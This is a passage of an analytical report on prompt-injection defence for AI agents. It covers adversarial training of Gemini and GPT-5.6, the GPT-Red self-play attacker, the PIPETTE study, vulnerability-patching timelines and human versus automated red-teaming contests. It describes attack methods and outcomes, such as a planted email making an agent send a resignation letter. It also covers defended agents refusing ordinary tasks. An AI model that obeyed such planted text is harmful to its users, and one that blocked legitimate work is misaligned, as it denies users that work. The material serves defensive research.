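*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5, now an earlier generation of its models, against stronger attacks. The researchers wrote a varied set of conversations involving different tools and kinds of private information. Automated attackers then produced planted texts that got the model to leak the information, and another program generated thousands more from the successful ones. To get a correct response to each attack, the researchers added an explicit warning to the model's prompt and kept the responses that ignored the attacker. They fine-tuned Gemini on these examples and also applied reinforcement learning.

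To test whether the model would apply what it learned to new situations, the researchers included an email tool in the training and left out a calendar tool. They then ran new attacks against the trained model. The table shows the share of test conversations in which the most effective planted text made the model send out a fictional passport number.

| Attack method | Email tool, Gemini 2.0 | Email tool, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.5 |
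|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate across the six comparisons fell from 89% to 42%. Beam Search, which attaches strings of random-looking tokens, almost stopped working, even with the calendar tool. The other two methods, which write in ordinary language, did better. TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, has one model write variations on an attack while another scores them and discards the weak ones. Training cut TAP's success rate by nearly half with the email tool but hardly at all with the calendar tool. TAP also needed no more queries to reach its best result against Gemini 2.5 than against Gemini 2.0.

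The two models differ in more than their adversarial training, so the table does not isolate the effect of that training. Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it easier to attack in ordinary language. They also observe that models that follow instructions better sometimes follow an attacker's instructions better too.

Before running these attacks, Shi and colleagues tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved five tools that were absent from the adversarial training. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that if they had stopped there, they would have wrongly judged Gemini 2.5 highly resistant. They recommend adversarial training as one layer of defence among several.

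### Training the attacker and the defenders together

GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI described in July 2026, comes closer to the loop in the formula. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models learn at the same time. Each round has these steps:

1. The training program selects a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker (such as leaking a key) and one place where the attacker may plant text.
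2. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender, reads the results and revises its approach.
3. GPT-Red submits a final attack. Automatic checks set its reward to zero if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach.
4. The program plants the final attack and lets the defender continue with its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
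6. The training algorithm updates the weights of both models.

GPT-Red thus performs the inner maximization, and the defenders perform the outer minimization. In one long run, OpenAI recorded that the attacker's success rate rose as the attacker discovered a new approach, fell when the defender learned to resist it, and rose again with the next approach.

In a smaller experiment, OpenAI tested whether an attacker that keeps learning produces better defenders. It trained defenders against three attackers: a fixed language model, the same kind of model but able to test its attacks on the defender, and an attacker trained by self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant to direct injections kept out of training, in which the attack arrives in a message to the model. This is the most direct evidence for searching during training,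 although it does not cover instructions planted in emails or web pages.

The number of defenders also mattered. When trained against only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI then trained an attacker against nine different models, and many attacks that beat one model failed against the others because the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

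According to OpenAI, GPT-Red had finished its training before the company used it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6, the model it wanted to protect. GPT-5.6 therefore learned from a strong attacker's output, but it was not one of the defenders in GPT-Red's training, and GPT-Red did not learn from its responses. OpenAI has repeated the process with stronger attackers for successive models.

### Whose attacks GPT-5.6 resists

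OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and that it fails one-sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark as the company's best model from four months earlier. But a model trained on GPT-Red's attacks may have learned to recognise patterns specific to those attacks, so it matters where the attacks in each test came from.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
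|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attacks succeeded |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole type of task kept out of training | GPT-Red | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Scenarios from a 2025 public competition | GPT-Red, with repeated tries at the model | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Text that imitates the model's own reasoning | An attacking model trained to specialise in it | The model resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
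| Recorded attacks from the same competition | People | No attack succeeded, after OpenAI corrected one grading error |
| Tensor Trust, a benchmark built from an online game | Players | The model did better than GPT-5.1 |

The second row reports the hardest test of generalisation in the group. For part of it, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked on another model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept agentic coding out of the training. GPT-5.6 did better than its predecessors on these tests, which shows that the training carried over to harder attacks and unfamiliar tasks. But about one attack in nine still succeeded in its best result, and nearly half did in its worst. OpenAI warns that errors in labels and scoring can keep any model from reaching 100%, but it does not say how much of the shortfall they explain.

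Only the tests in the last two rows use attacks from outside OpenAI, and both use fixed collections. People wrote the competition attacks before GPT-5.6 existed, so nobody had adapted them to it. Gemini 2.5 also looked strong against old attacks. The adaptive attacker in the third row is GPT-Red again. OpenAI has published no test in which an outside attacker adapts to GPT-5.6, as attackers will when the model is in use.

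*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of the previous model, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had trained on attacks from predecessors of GPT-Red. Seven fixed attack templates succeeded in 0.8% of AgentDojo cases. The researchers then pooled the attacks found by two adaptive programs and a group of paid experts. When they tried all of these on a set of banking tasks, at least one worked in 19% of cases. The rate rose from zero to 14.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and from 29.2% to 83.3% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

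The fixed and pooled tests used different sets of tasks, so the increases are only approximate. There is also no copy of GPT-5.5 without the attack training for comparison, so some of its resistance may come from other parts of its training. Still, 19% is far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues recorded for MetaSecAlign. Large developers appear to have made their models much harder to hijack, but tests with old attacks greatly understate how often an adaptive attacker will succeed.

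### More attacks or more kinds of attack

In the PIPETTE study, published in November 2026, training on the larger collection of attacks usually produced the more vulnerable agent. The researchers ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the small model Qwen3-4B, each on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

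The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three attack methods that were not used in training either copy. One was a fixed attack, and the other two, TAP and a genetic search, could make about 250 attempts per task and adjust to the agent's behaviour. For each copy, the researchers reported the result of the most successful method. After reinforcement learning, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

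He and colleagues repeated the comparison with supervised fine-tuning and with a second model, Llama-8B. They also added their own attack program, PIPETTE-Red, as a third. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 40, in which the best of the three attack programs hijacked the trained model.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
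| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

This is probably because PISmith's extra attacks mostly repeated a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Training on many rewordings of one trick teaches the defender about only one weakness. Both programs include measures to encourage variety, but these apply to the wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its own measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

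PIPETTE-Red rewards variety of method instead. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The program converts the descriptions into lists of numbers and uses a statistical technique, dictionary learning, to reduce them to a catalogue of 32 basic strategies. When a new attack succeeds, the program looks up the strategies that come closest to it. Another model then grades how fully they explain the new attack, and the program converts the grade to a score between 0 and 1. The bonus for variety is:

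bonus = success × (1 − explained)

Success is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. The bonus for a working attack ranges from 0, if the catalogue fully explains it, to 1, if the catalogue cannot explain it at all. A failed attack earns nothing, however original, so the program gets no reward for writing nonsense. It rebuilds the catalogue every 25 training steps and keeps the old strategies, so the attacker cannot collect the bonus again by returning to an earlier trick.

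To check their explanation, the researchers built a catalogue from each program's attacks and used the same scoring to measure how well each catalogue explained a set of attacks that none of the programs had produced. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early in training, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60.

### How far to trust a test of 40 tasks

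If the two copies were equally vulnerable and every task were an independent trial, a gap as wide as the one between 19 and 11 would still appear by chance about one time in ten. In the other three comparisons, the two older programs differ by only one or two tasks, and in one of them the larger collection produced the safer model. The results show that a bigger collection does not guarantee a better defence, but they are too limited to show that it usually makes the defence worse.

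The case for variety is stronger, because PIPETTE-Red's attacks produced the most resistant model in all four comparisons. But PIPETTE-Red also collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama-8B, so variety, number or both could explain its success. A cleaner experiment would train two models on the same number of attacks, several thousand each, with one set using a few strategies and the other using many. He and colleagues say they have not shown that narrow coverage is the only cause of the differences. Nobody has checked their grading model against human judgement.

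The researchers also limited the 40 tasks to ones in which simple attacks had already hijacked an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the figures describe known weak spots rather than an agent's average risk.

PIPETTE also includes its own method of training the defender. With both parts in use, the adaptive attacks hijacked at most 1 of 40 tasks on Llama-8B, 2 on the larger Qwen3.6-27B and 4 on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. Before this training, the genetic search had hijacked 7, 28 and 37 tasks on these models, respectively.

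Those are large improvements, but the attackers were weak. The model that wrote their attacks had only four billion weights and was told nothing about how PIPETTE works. He and colleagues also tested MetaSecAlign, and their genetic search succeeded against it in 12.5% of tasks. The search by Nasr and colleagues, which used the far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro to write attacks, succeeded in 96%. The two studies used different tasks and perhaps different sizes of MetaSecAlign, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a stronger attacker would get past PIPETTE more often too.

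### Agents that resist by doing less

An agent that refuses to read email cannot fall for an attack in an email. Refusal is often the right response to a jailbreak, but an email that contains a prompt injection may also contain information the user needs. A low attack success rate is therefore of little use if the agent no longer completes its tasks.

Standard adversarial training can make models worse at ordinary tasks. He et al. tested their models on 97 attack-free AgentDojo tasks. Llama-8B completed 40% of them before training, 15% after supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, and 16% after supervised fine-tuning on PISmith's. In tests with attacks, these two fine-tuned copies were hijacked in only 6 and 8 of the 40 tasks, respectively, but some of that apparent resistance may reflect their lower ability to complete tasks at all. Reinforcement learning reduced completion less,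 but Llama-8B still fell to between 26% and 30%. Qwen3-4B lost less, falling from 62% to between 49% and 61%.

The reward in ordinary reinforcement learning may be part of the cause. An agent scores 0 whether it obeys the attacker or ignores the attack but gives up on the user's task. These mistakes need different corrections, but the score doesn't show which step went wrong.

PIPETTE's defensive training gives more detailed feedback. It first teaches the agent to check whether the material it has just read contains instructions, and whether its next action serves the user's request. Then, for each token the agent produces, the training program calculates how likely that token would have been if the prompt had included an instruction to ignore the planted text, and how likely if the prompt had included an instruction to obey it. The token's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the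 first probability to the second. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is about 1.1, and because it is positive, training makes the token more likely. The developer can calculate these scores because it planted the attack and knows where it is.

After training with this method, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of the ordinary tasks and Llama-8B 41%, both slightly more than before. Qwen3.6-27B lost about one percentage point on ordinary tasks, but the share of user tasks it completed under the genetic attack fell more, from 97.5% to 90%.

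The large developers report little or no loss of other abilities. Shi and colleagues found no noticeable decline in Gemini 2.5 and point to its high ranking on a public leaderboard at launch. That ranking is weak evidence, because most of the leaderboard's questions do not involve an agent reading suspicious documents. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that it also tested for over-refusal, the rejection of legitimate requests, but its announcement gives no figures. Results from the smaller models show that the loss is avoidable, but that developers have to measure it.

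### Harmless training that opens a hole

Later training can also weaken an agent's resistance, even if it contains no attacks. Zhang and colleagues gave six models two conflicting requests, one as text and one as an image of text. The models followed the text 2 to 300 times as often, although they could read the images without difficulty and nearly always obeyed an image when it was the only instruction.

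The researchers trace this to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions, mostly using text. Text injections succeeded against Qwen3.5-9B in 2.4% of cases before this stage and 69% after it, while the success rate for injections shown as images rose only from zero to 4.8%. A model that rarely follows instructions will also rarely follow an attacker's, so the low rates before tuning don't mean that the model was secure.

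To test the explanation, Zhang and colleagues turned harmless instructions into images and fine-tuned three open-weight models to follow them. The success rate of injections shown as images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points in all three models. Since the training data contained no attacks, the models had become easier to hijack by learning that a picture can contain an instruction.

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence outside the model that converts untrusted text to an image before the model reads it. It cut the success rate of the pooled attacks from 97.6% to 9.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 100% to 97.8% on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The defence depends on models still treating images mainly as things to describe. Developers are now training agents to operate computers by looking at the screen, and Zhang and colleagues expect that training to weaken this tendency. A developer who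 trains a model this way would have to repeat the security tests afterwards, including tests with images.

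## How quickly a new threat can be answered

Even when retraining works, it protects nobody until users have the new model. The delay depends on a series of stages, most of them outside the training run, and attackers act on their own schedule in the meantime.

### From discovery to a protected user

Someone first has to discover the threat and report it to the people who can fix it, usually keeping the details private in the meantime. The model developer then turns the details into labelled training examples, trains the model on them, tests it for security and for lost abilities, and releases it. Companies that run their own copy have to install the new model, while the provider of a hosted service can switch all its users over at once.

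The table follows two threats through these stages: a software flaw that a developer learns about from public records, and a prompt injection that the developer's own automated attacker finds. Numbers with an asterisk are illustrative. The others come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's effort to find flaws in important software. Serious flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found took two weeks on average to patch, and by convention the finder publishes the details about 45 days after the patch.

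| Stage | Software flaw, from public records | Prompt injection, found in-house | Does more compute shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Day 0 | Day 0 | Yes, by widening the search |
| Disclosure | 14 days to a patch, then 45 to publication | None needed | Hardly |
| Entry into a dataset | 30 days* | 2 days* | Partly, because models can label examples that people then check |
| Training | 14 days* | 14 days* | Yes |
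| Testing | 21 days* | 21 days* | Partly, because automated tests speed up but human review does not |
| Release | 30 days* | 7 days* | No |
| Adoption | 14 days* | 1 day* | No |
| Total | 168 days | 45 days | |

If extra computing power cut training from 14 days to 2 and testing from 21 to 10, it would save 23 days in both cases. That is half the total for the in-house attack but only 14% for the software flaw. A developer that finds its own attacks skips the slowest stages and can also spend money to shorten a larger share of the remaining time.

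The example assumes that a training run starts as soon as the data is ready. If a developer trains only once every *T* days, a threat that arrives at a random moment waits *T*/2 days on average and *T* at worst, so a quarterly schedule would add about 45 days on average. Disclosure can also take longer than in the table. Daniel dos Santos of the security firm Forescout says in ITPro's *Brace yourselves for a vulnerability explosion, Forescout warns* that confirming a flaw and assigning its CVE identifier can take up to about three months. Training a small model, however, may take almost no time. Dou and colleagues updated their detector in under nine minutes per window, so nearly all the delay for such a model would come from the other stages.

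### OpenAI's response loop for Atlas

In December 2025, OpenAI described an example of the in-house route, a "rapid response loop" for its Atlas browser agent that begins when its automated attacker finds a new class of successful prompt injection. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter.

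OpenAI then trains updated versions of the agent against the attacker, prioritizing attacks that the current agent fails to resist. Its staff also study the records of successful attacks for weaknesses outside the model, such as gaps in monitoring or in the safety instructions that accompany each request. The December update combined a retrained model with stronger safeguards of this kind, and all Atlas users had already received the new model when OpenAI announced it. If OpenAI notices outsiders using a technique in real attacks, it can also imitate the technique and train against it.

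OpenAI calls the loop rapid but does not date the discovery that prompted the update or state how long training, testing and rollout took, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the whole cycle took days or months. It also gives no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell whether the retrained model or the new safeguards did more.

The pace of OpenAI's main releases roughly indicates how often it can deliver new training. In July 2026 the company described training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, and by early December the UK's AI Security Institute had tested two successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a new leading model every two or three months, and the Atlas update shows that OpenAI can also retrain a single product. But a new model may not have been trained on recent data. In *Trident*, the Gemini model that wrote rules for detecting 2026 malware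 had a training cutoff of January 2025.

### The attackers' clock

Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit flaws range from several months to less than zero, because researchers measure from different events and count different flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. The median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. For 23% of the flaws, that evidence dated from the day of publication or earlier, compared with 29% in 2025.

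In the worked example, the retrained model reaches users 109 days after the flaw becomes public. By then, attackers would already be using more than half of the flaws on a list like Garrity's. A model retrained on public records could not have arrived in time for the 23%, however short the later stages were, though a model might still have recognised such a flaw from its knowledge of older ones.

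The negative figure is Czarniak's average, which puts exploitation seven days before the patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, gives the same estimate. A few very early attacks can pull this mean below zero. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, although the owners had ten days to install nine of the ten patches. The figure is good evidence that zero-day attacks are common, but not of how long owners have to patch a typical flaw.

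Attackers have also become faster at turning a known flaw into a working attack. Alexander Leslie of the security firm Recorded Future says in Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) that the average time this takes fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026.

The number of flaws that attackers exploit has grown much more slowly than the number disclosed. VulnCheck added 10% more flaws to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of new CVEs rose by 45%. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, about as many as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. Rapid7 (2026), however, which counts only newly disclosed, high-severity flaws, found that the number with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation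 often surfaces long after publication, so the 2026 figures may still rise.

The US government has begun to set deadlines on this timescale. In June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a binding directive that ordered federal agencies to fix the riskiest flaws first and allowed them to defer others (CISA, 2026). CyberScoop reports that agencies must fix a flaw within three days, and check whether anyone has already broken in, if it meets all four criteria: attackers are known to be exploiting it, they can automate the attack, it gives them total control, and the affected device is publicly exposed. The deadlines take effect on 7 December 2026. Even the in-house route in the worked example would have to be fifteen times faster to meet a three-day limit.

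### Gaps in the vulnerability database

Much of this training relies on public records that are also falling behind. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, counted 49,972 CVEs in 2025 and forecast about 59,000 for 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). In June it raised the forecast to about 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The actual count passed 100,000 on 13 November, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). Some of the growth comes from organisations adding old flaws to the catalogue rather than from new discoveries.

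NIST used to try to add details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to every CVE entry in its database, a process it calls enrichment. On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would stop trying to enrich every entry. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and a backlog had been growing since early 2024. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. The same number in 2026 would cover at most 42% of the year's CVEs.

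NIST now gives priority to three groups of flaws, according to AlgeriaTech's *What NIST actually changed* (2026): those in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in software that a presidential order defines as critical. It aims to enrich the first group within one business day. Other entries still appear in the database, labelled "Lowest Priority". NIST moved its backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitting body has supplied one, and it re-examines an altered entry only if it knows that the change matters.

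Docker, which makes software for packaging and running programs, expects fewer entries to carry severity scores, product lists and CWE types as a result. The effect on AI training is a fairly direct inference. A developer uses the product list to find the affected code, and the CWE type to balance the examples or to hold some types back for testing, as Nie and colleagues did. An entry without these details will either be left out of the dataset or take its label from another source.

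The organisations that submit CVEs supply some of the missing labels, and a model can guess the rest from patches. These guesses may be poor, as DeepSeek-R1's were in tests by Li and colleagues. Newer models probably do better, but a developer would have to check.

The complete entries will also be a skewed sample. Garrity reports that VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against its decoy servers, and that CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. A flaw can therefore be under attack without qualifying for NIST's fastest treatment. A model trained mostly on complete entries would learn more about government and critical software than about other software.

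### Faster fixes and their weaknesses

The closest substitute for retraining is to let the model look up current advisories as it works. A coding assistant that checks each library version against the latest records can use a new advisory within minutes of its publication. Version limits from an outside source worked well in the tests by Wang and colleagues, but a lookup returns only what someone has published. A search by product will also miss any NIST entry that has no product list. If an agent reads advisories from the open web, an attacker could plant instructions in one.

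An engineer can update a filter within hours of seeing a new attack, without changing the model or asking users to do anything. But attackers can evade a narrow filter by rewording the attack, and a broad filter blocks legitimate documents. As with adversarial training on a fixed list, the engineer also needs an example of the attack first.

Removing a permission is about as quick and does not depend on recognising the attack. If an agent cannot send email, no planted instruction can make it send a resignation letter that way, but it also cannot send email for its user. Requiring the user to approve each message lets the agent keep sending email, but relies on the user to read what they approve.

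A software patch removes a particular flaw for good. Retraining cannot replace it, because even a model that recognises the flaw perfectly leaves it in the code. Patching can still be slow. Tenable (2026), citing Verizon's 2026 report, gives the median time organisations took to patch as 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Some of that time is spent checking that the patch breaks nothing, which commonly takes two to six weeks for ordinary packages, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). The article draws on a study by the security firm Tuskira, which estimates that three to five months pass between a private report of an open-source flaw and a working fix inside a company. That is not much shorter than the 168 days in the worked example.

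A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find what changed. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) that AI agents can now turn such public clues into working attacks. This makes it less useful to keep the details private for a few weeks, and more important to release and install patches quickly.

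### More flaws than people can fix

AI now finds flaws so quickly that patching has become the slowest part of securing much open-source software. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count of the flaws its models have found in such software. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, many without independent review, and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. It describes human review as the rate-limiting step and says that many confirmed flaws have not yet gone to maintainers because of limited capacity.

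Tuskira's study of an earlier stage of the same programme found that Anthropic was reporting about 25 verified flaws a day while maintainers visibly fixed about one and a half. Only 6% of the 1,596 reported flaws had a patch then. That share has since doubled, but the number without a known patch has risen from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. The two-week average for patching a serious flaw can include only flaws that someone has patched, and those are probably the easier or more urgent ones, so it does not necessarily conflict with these figures.

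Some of the shortfall may not be real, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic said in May that many reports were still recent. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches "weird" and criticised the company for withholding details. But maintainers describe the same problem, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down.

Most of their difficulty is in assessing reports. OpenSSL used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now receives as many as 70, according to *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, an Infosecurity Magazine article by a member of the project. Of just over 400 vulnerability reports in a year, 43 led to a CVE. An experienced engineer still had to assess the others, and establishing that nobody can exploit a flaw is often harder than confirming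 that someone can. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a similar pattern at curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. Each report takes hours to days to assess, and better reports take longer, but the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw.

Some projects have responded by discouraging reports. Curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for finding flaws, and Google stopped accepting submissions to its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* (2026). Google plans to reconsider in early 2027. These decisions reduce the number of bad reports but may delay reports of real flaws.

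Companies that own their code have coped better. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July 2026 update, compared with 309 a year earlier, Business Standard reports. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to customers fixing their own software, without having to go through volunteers. So AI can help organisations write patches faster, as well as find flaws faster, when they can also decide what to release.

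Hendrix and Faler report outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, which suggested that rushed patches were breaking systems. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs that month that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked. In its June analysis, FIRST found that the number of flaws needing urgent action had stayed flat. This is another reason to expect that defenders can cope, because a team that can identify those flaws has far less to patch than the total suggests.

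## Human and automated attackers on the same tasks

Studies that set human and automated attackers on the same tasks have produced opposite results, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted and how many tries each side had. In one study, people broke every scenario and a program broke 69%. In another, people broke 13% and a program broke 84%.

### Success per attempt and success per scenario

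A scenario is one task with one goal for the attacker, such as getting an email agent to forward a bank statement. Success per attempt is the share of all attempts that work. Success per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, 500 attempts would have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. A researcher could truthfully report either 0.5% or 92% for the same attacker and agent. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who receives a single malicious email, and the higher one to a tester checking whether a weakness exists.

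Real attempts are not independent, and a large public competition gives an idea of how much this matters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest run by the AI security company Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The targets were agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

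Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model. People made about 12,000 attempts on it across 37 scenarios, roughly 324 per scenario, and about 0.5% succeeded. They broke 13 of the scenarios (35%), but would have been expected to break about 80% if the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed.

One likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose people make equal numbers of attempts on ten scenarios, eight of which are unbreakable, and attempts on the other two succeed 2.5% of the time. The average is still 0.5% per attempt, but no number of attempts will break more than two scenarios. Attempts also aren't independent, because someone who rewords a failed trick will often fail again for the same reason. Learning has the opposite effect, since attackers improve as they study their failures and reuse what worked.

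Randomness in the model's responses also adds noise, because the same attack can succeed once and fail the next time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

Successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so participants had not run out of working attacks by the end. These successes may include repeated use of the same weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates on the same model and scenario. An attack that was reworded or moved to another scenario counted again. For several models, successes rose faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it.

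The rates, which ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model, also don't estimate everyday risk. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action to trigger. Most of the models ran with their reasoning mode off, and the organisers had asked companies to switch off their separate filters.

### Typed and scripted attacks

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) report that automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. Their data come from Crucible, a free website of hacking challenges run by Dreadnode, the company whose testing agent Dheekonda and colleagues described. During a 400-day period ending in March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges, many of which involved getting a language model to reveal protected information. Users could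 type into a chat window or write a program to send their messages.

The two percentages are success rates across pairs of one user and one challenge, where a pair counts as a success if the user ever solved the challenge. Fewer than 2% of individual messages succeeded. Only 347 pairs, about 5% of the total, involved any automation, and in 187 of those the user also typed some attacks by hand.

The comparison is therefore between people who wrote scripts and people who did not. Users chose their own method, and those who can program an attack are probably more skilled and committed than the average visitor. The groups also differ in their number of attempts, partly because the researchers used the number of requests to sort sessions. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and language models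 to judge less obvious cases. Someone who typed five messages and lost interest would count as a manual failure. The headline figures do not adjust for skill or persistence.

On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, users who succeeded by typing their attacks manually were often about five times faster than those who succeeded with automation. Mulla and colleagues timed users from their first message to their solution, including breaks, so some of the difference may be time that the automated users spent writing code.

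Crucible is good evidence that systematic persistence works. It provides little evidence about whether a machine can replace a person, because a person had to devise every script and the targets were mostly chatbots from 2024.

### A crowd against one search

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published a more direct comparison. They ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, using tasks from AgentDojo and several of the defences they were studying. In 29 scenarios, they could compare the participants with the automated search they had used against MetaSecAlign. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded. The search, with up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 20 (69%).

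"People" here means anyone in the contest. Several hundred participants may have tried a given scenario, while the automated search was run on it only once. If 300 people each have an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.8%. The group can therefore succeed on every scenario even if most participants nearly always fail.

Individual participants' results are much closer to those of the search. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two participants succeeded in fewer than the search. Three people are too few to support a conclusion about experts in general, and participants spent different amounts of effort on different scenarios.

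Nasr and colleagues expect that their search would have done significantly better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot from run to run. If each run independently had a 69% chance of breaking each scenario, three runs would break 97% of them. The real gain would be smaller, since some targets were much harder than others. In a wider set of tests, the search broke 71% to 100% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the defence, but only 47% to 81% on GPT-5 Mini. Extending a single run would probably have helped less, because the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

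The participants had handicaps of their own. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. They lost points for long attacks, and they scored only if the agent also finished the user's task, whereas the search only had to achieve the attacker's goal. But they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use as it worked.

The claim that people beat every challenge also seems inconsistent with the study's breakdown, which lists success rates of 0.0% for a few combinations, such as GPT-5 behind one commercial filter. Rounding or the stricter rule for scoring points could explain this.

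Some of the human and automated success rates in the same study can't be compared directly. Against GPT-5 Mini with the Prompt Sandwiching defence, 0.2% to 0.3% of people's submissions succeeded, while the search broke 69% of scenarios. The first figure is a rate per submission on one scenario, and the second is a rate per scenario after up to 800 queries. Comparing them would make the search look hundreds of times better than people, although people collectively did better in the study.

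### How OpenAI arrived at 84% and 13%

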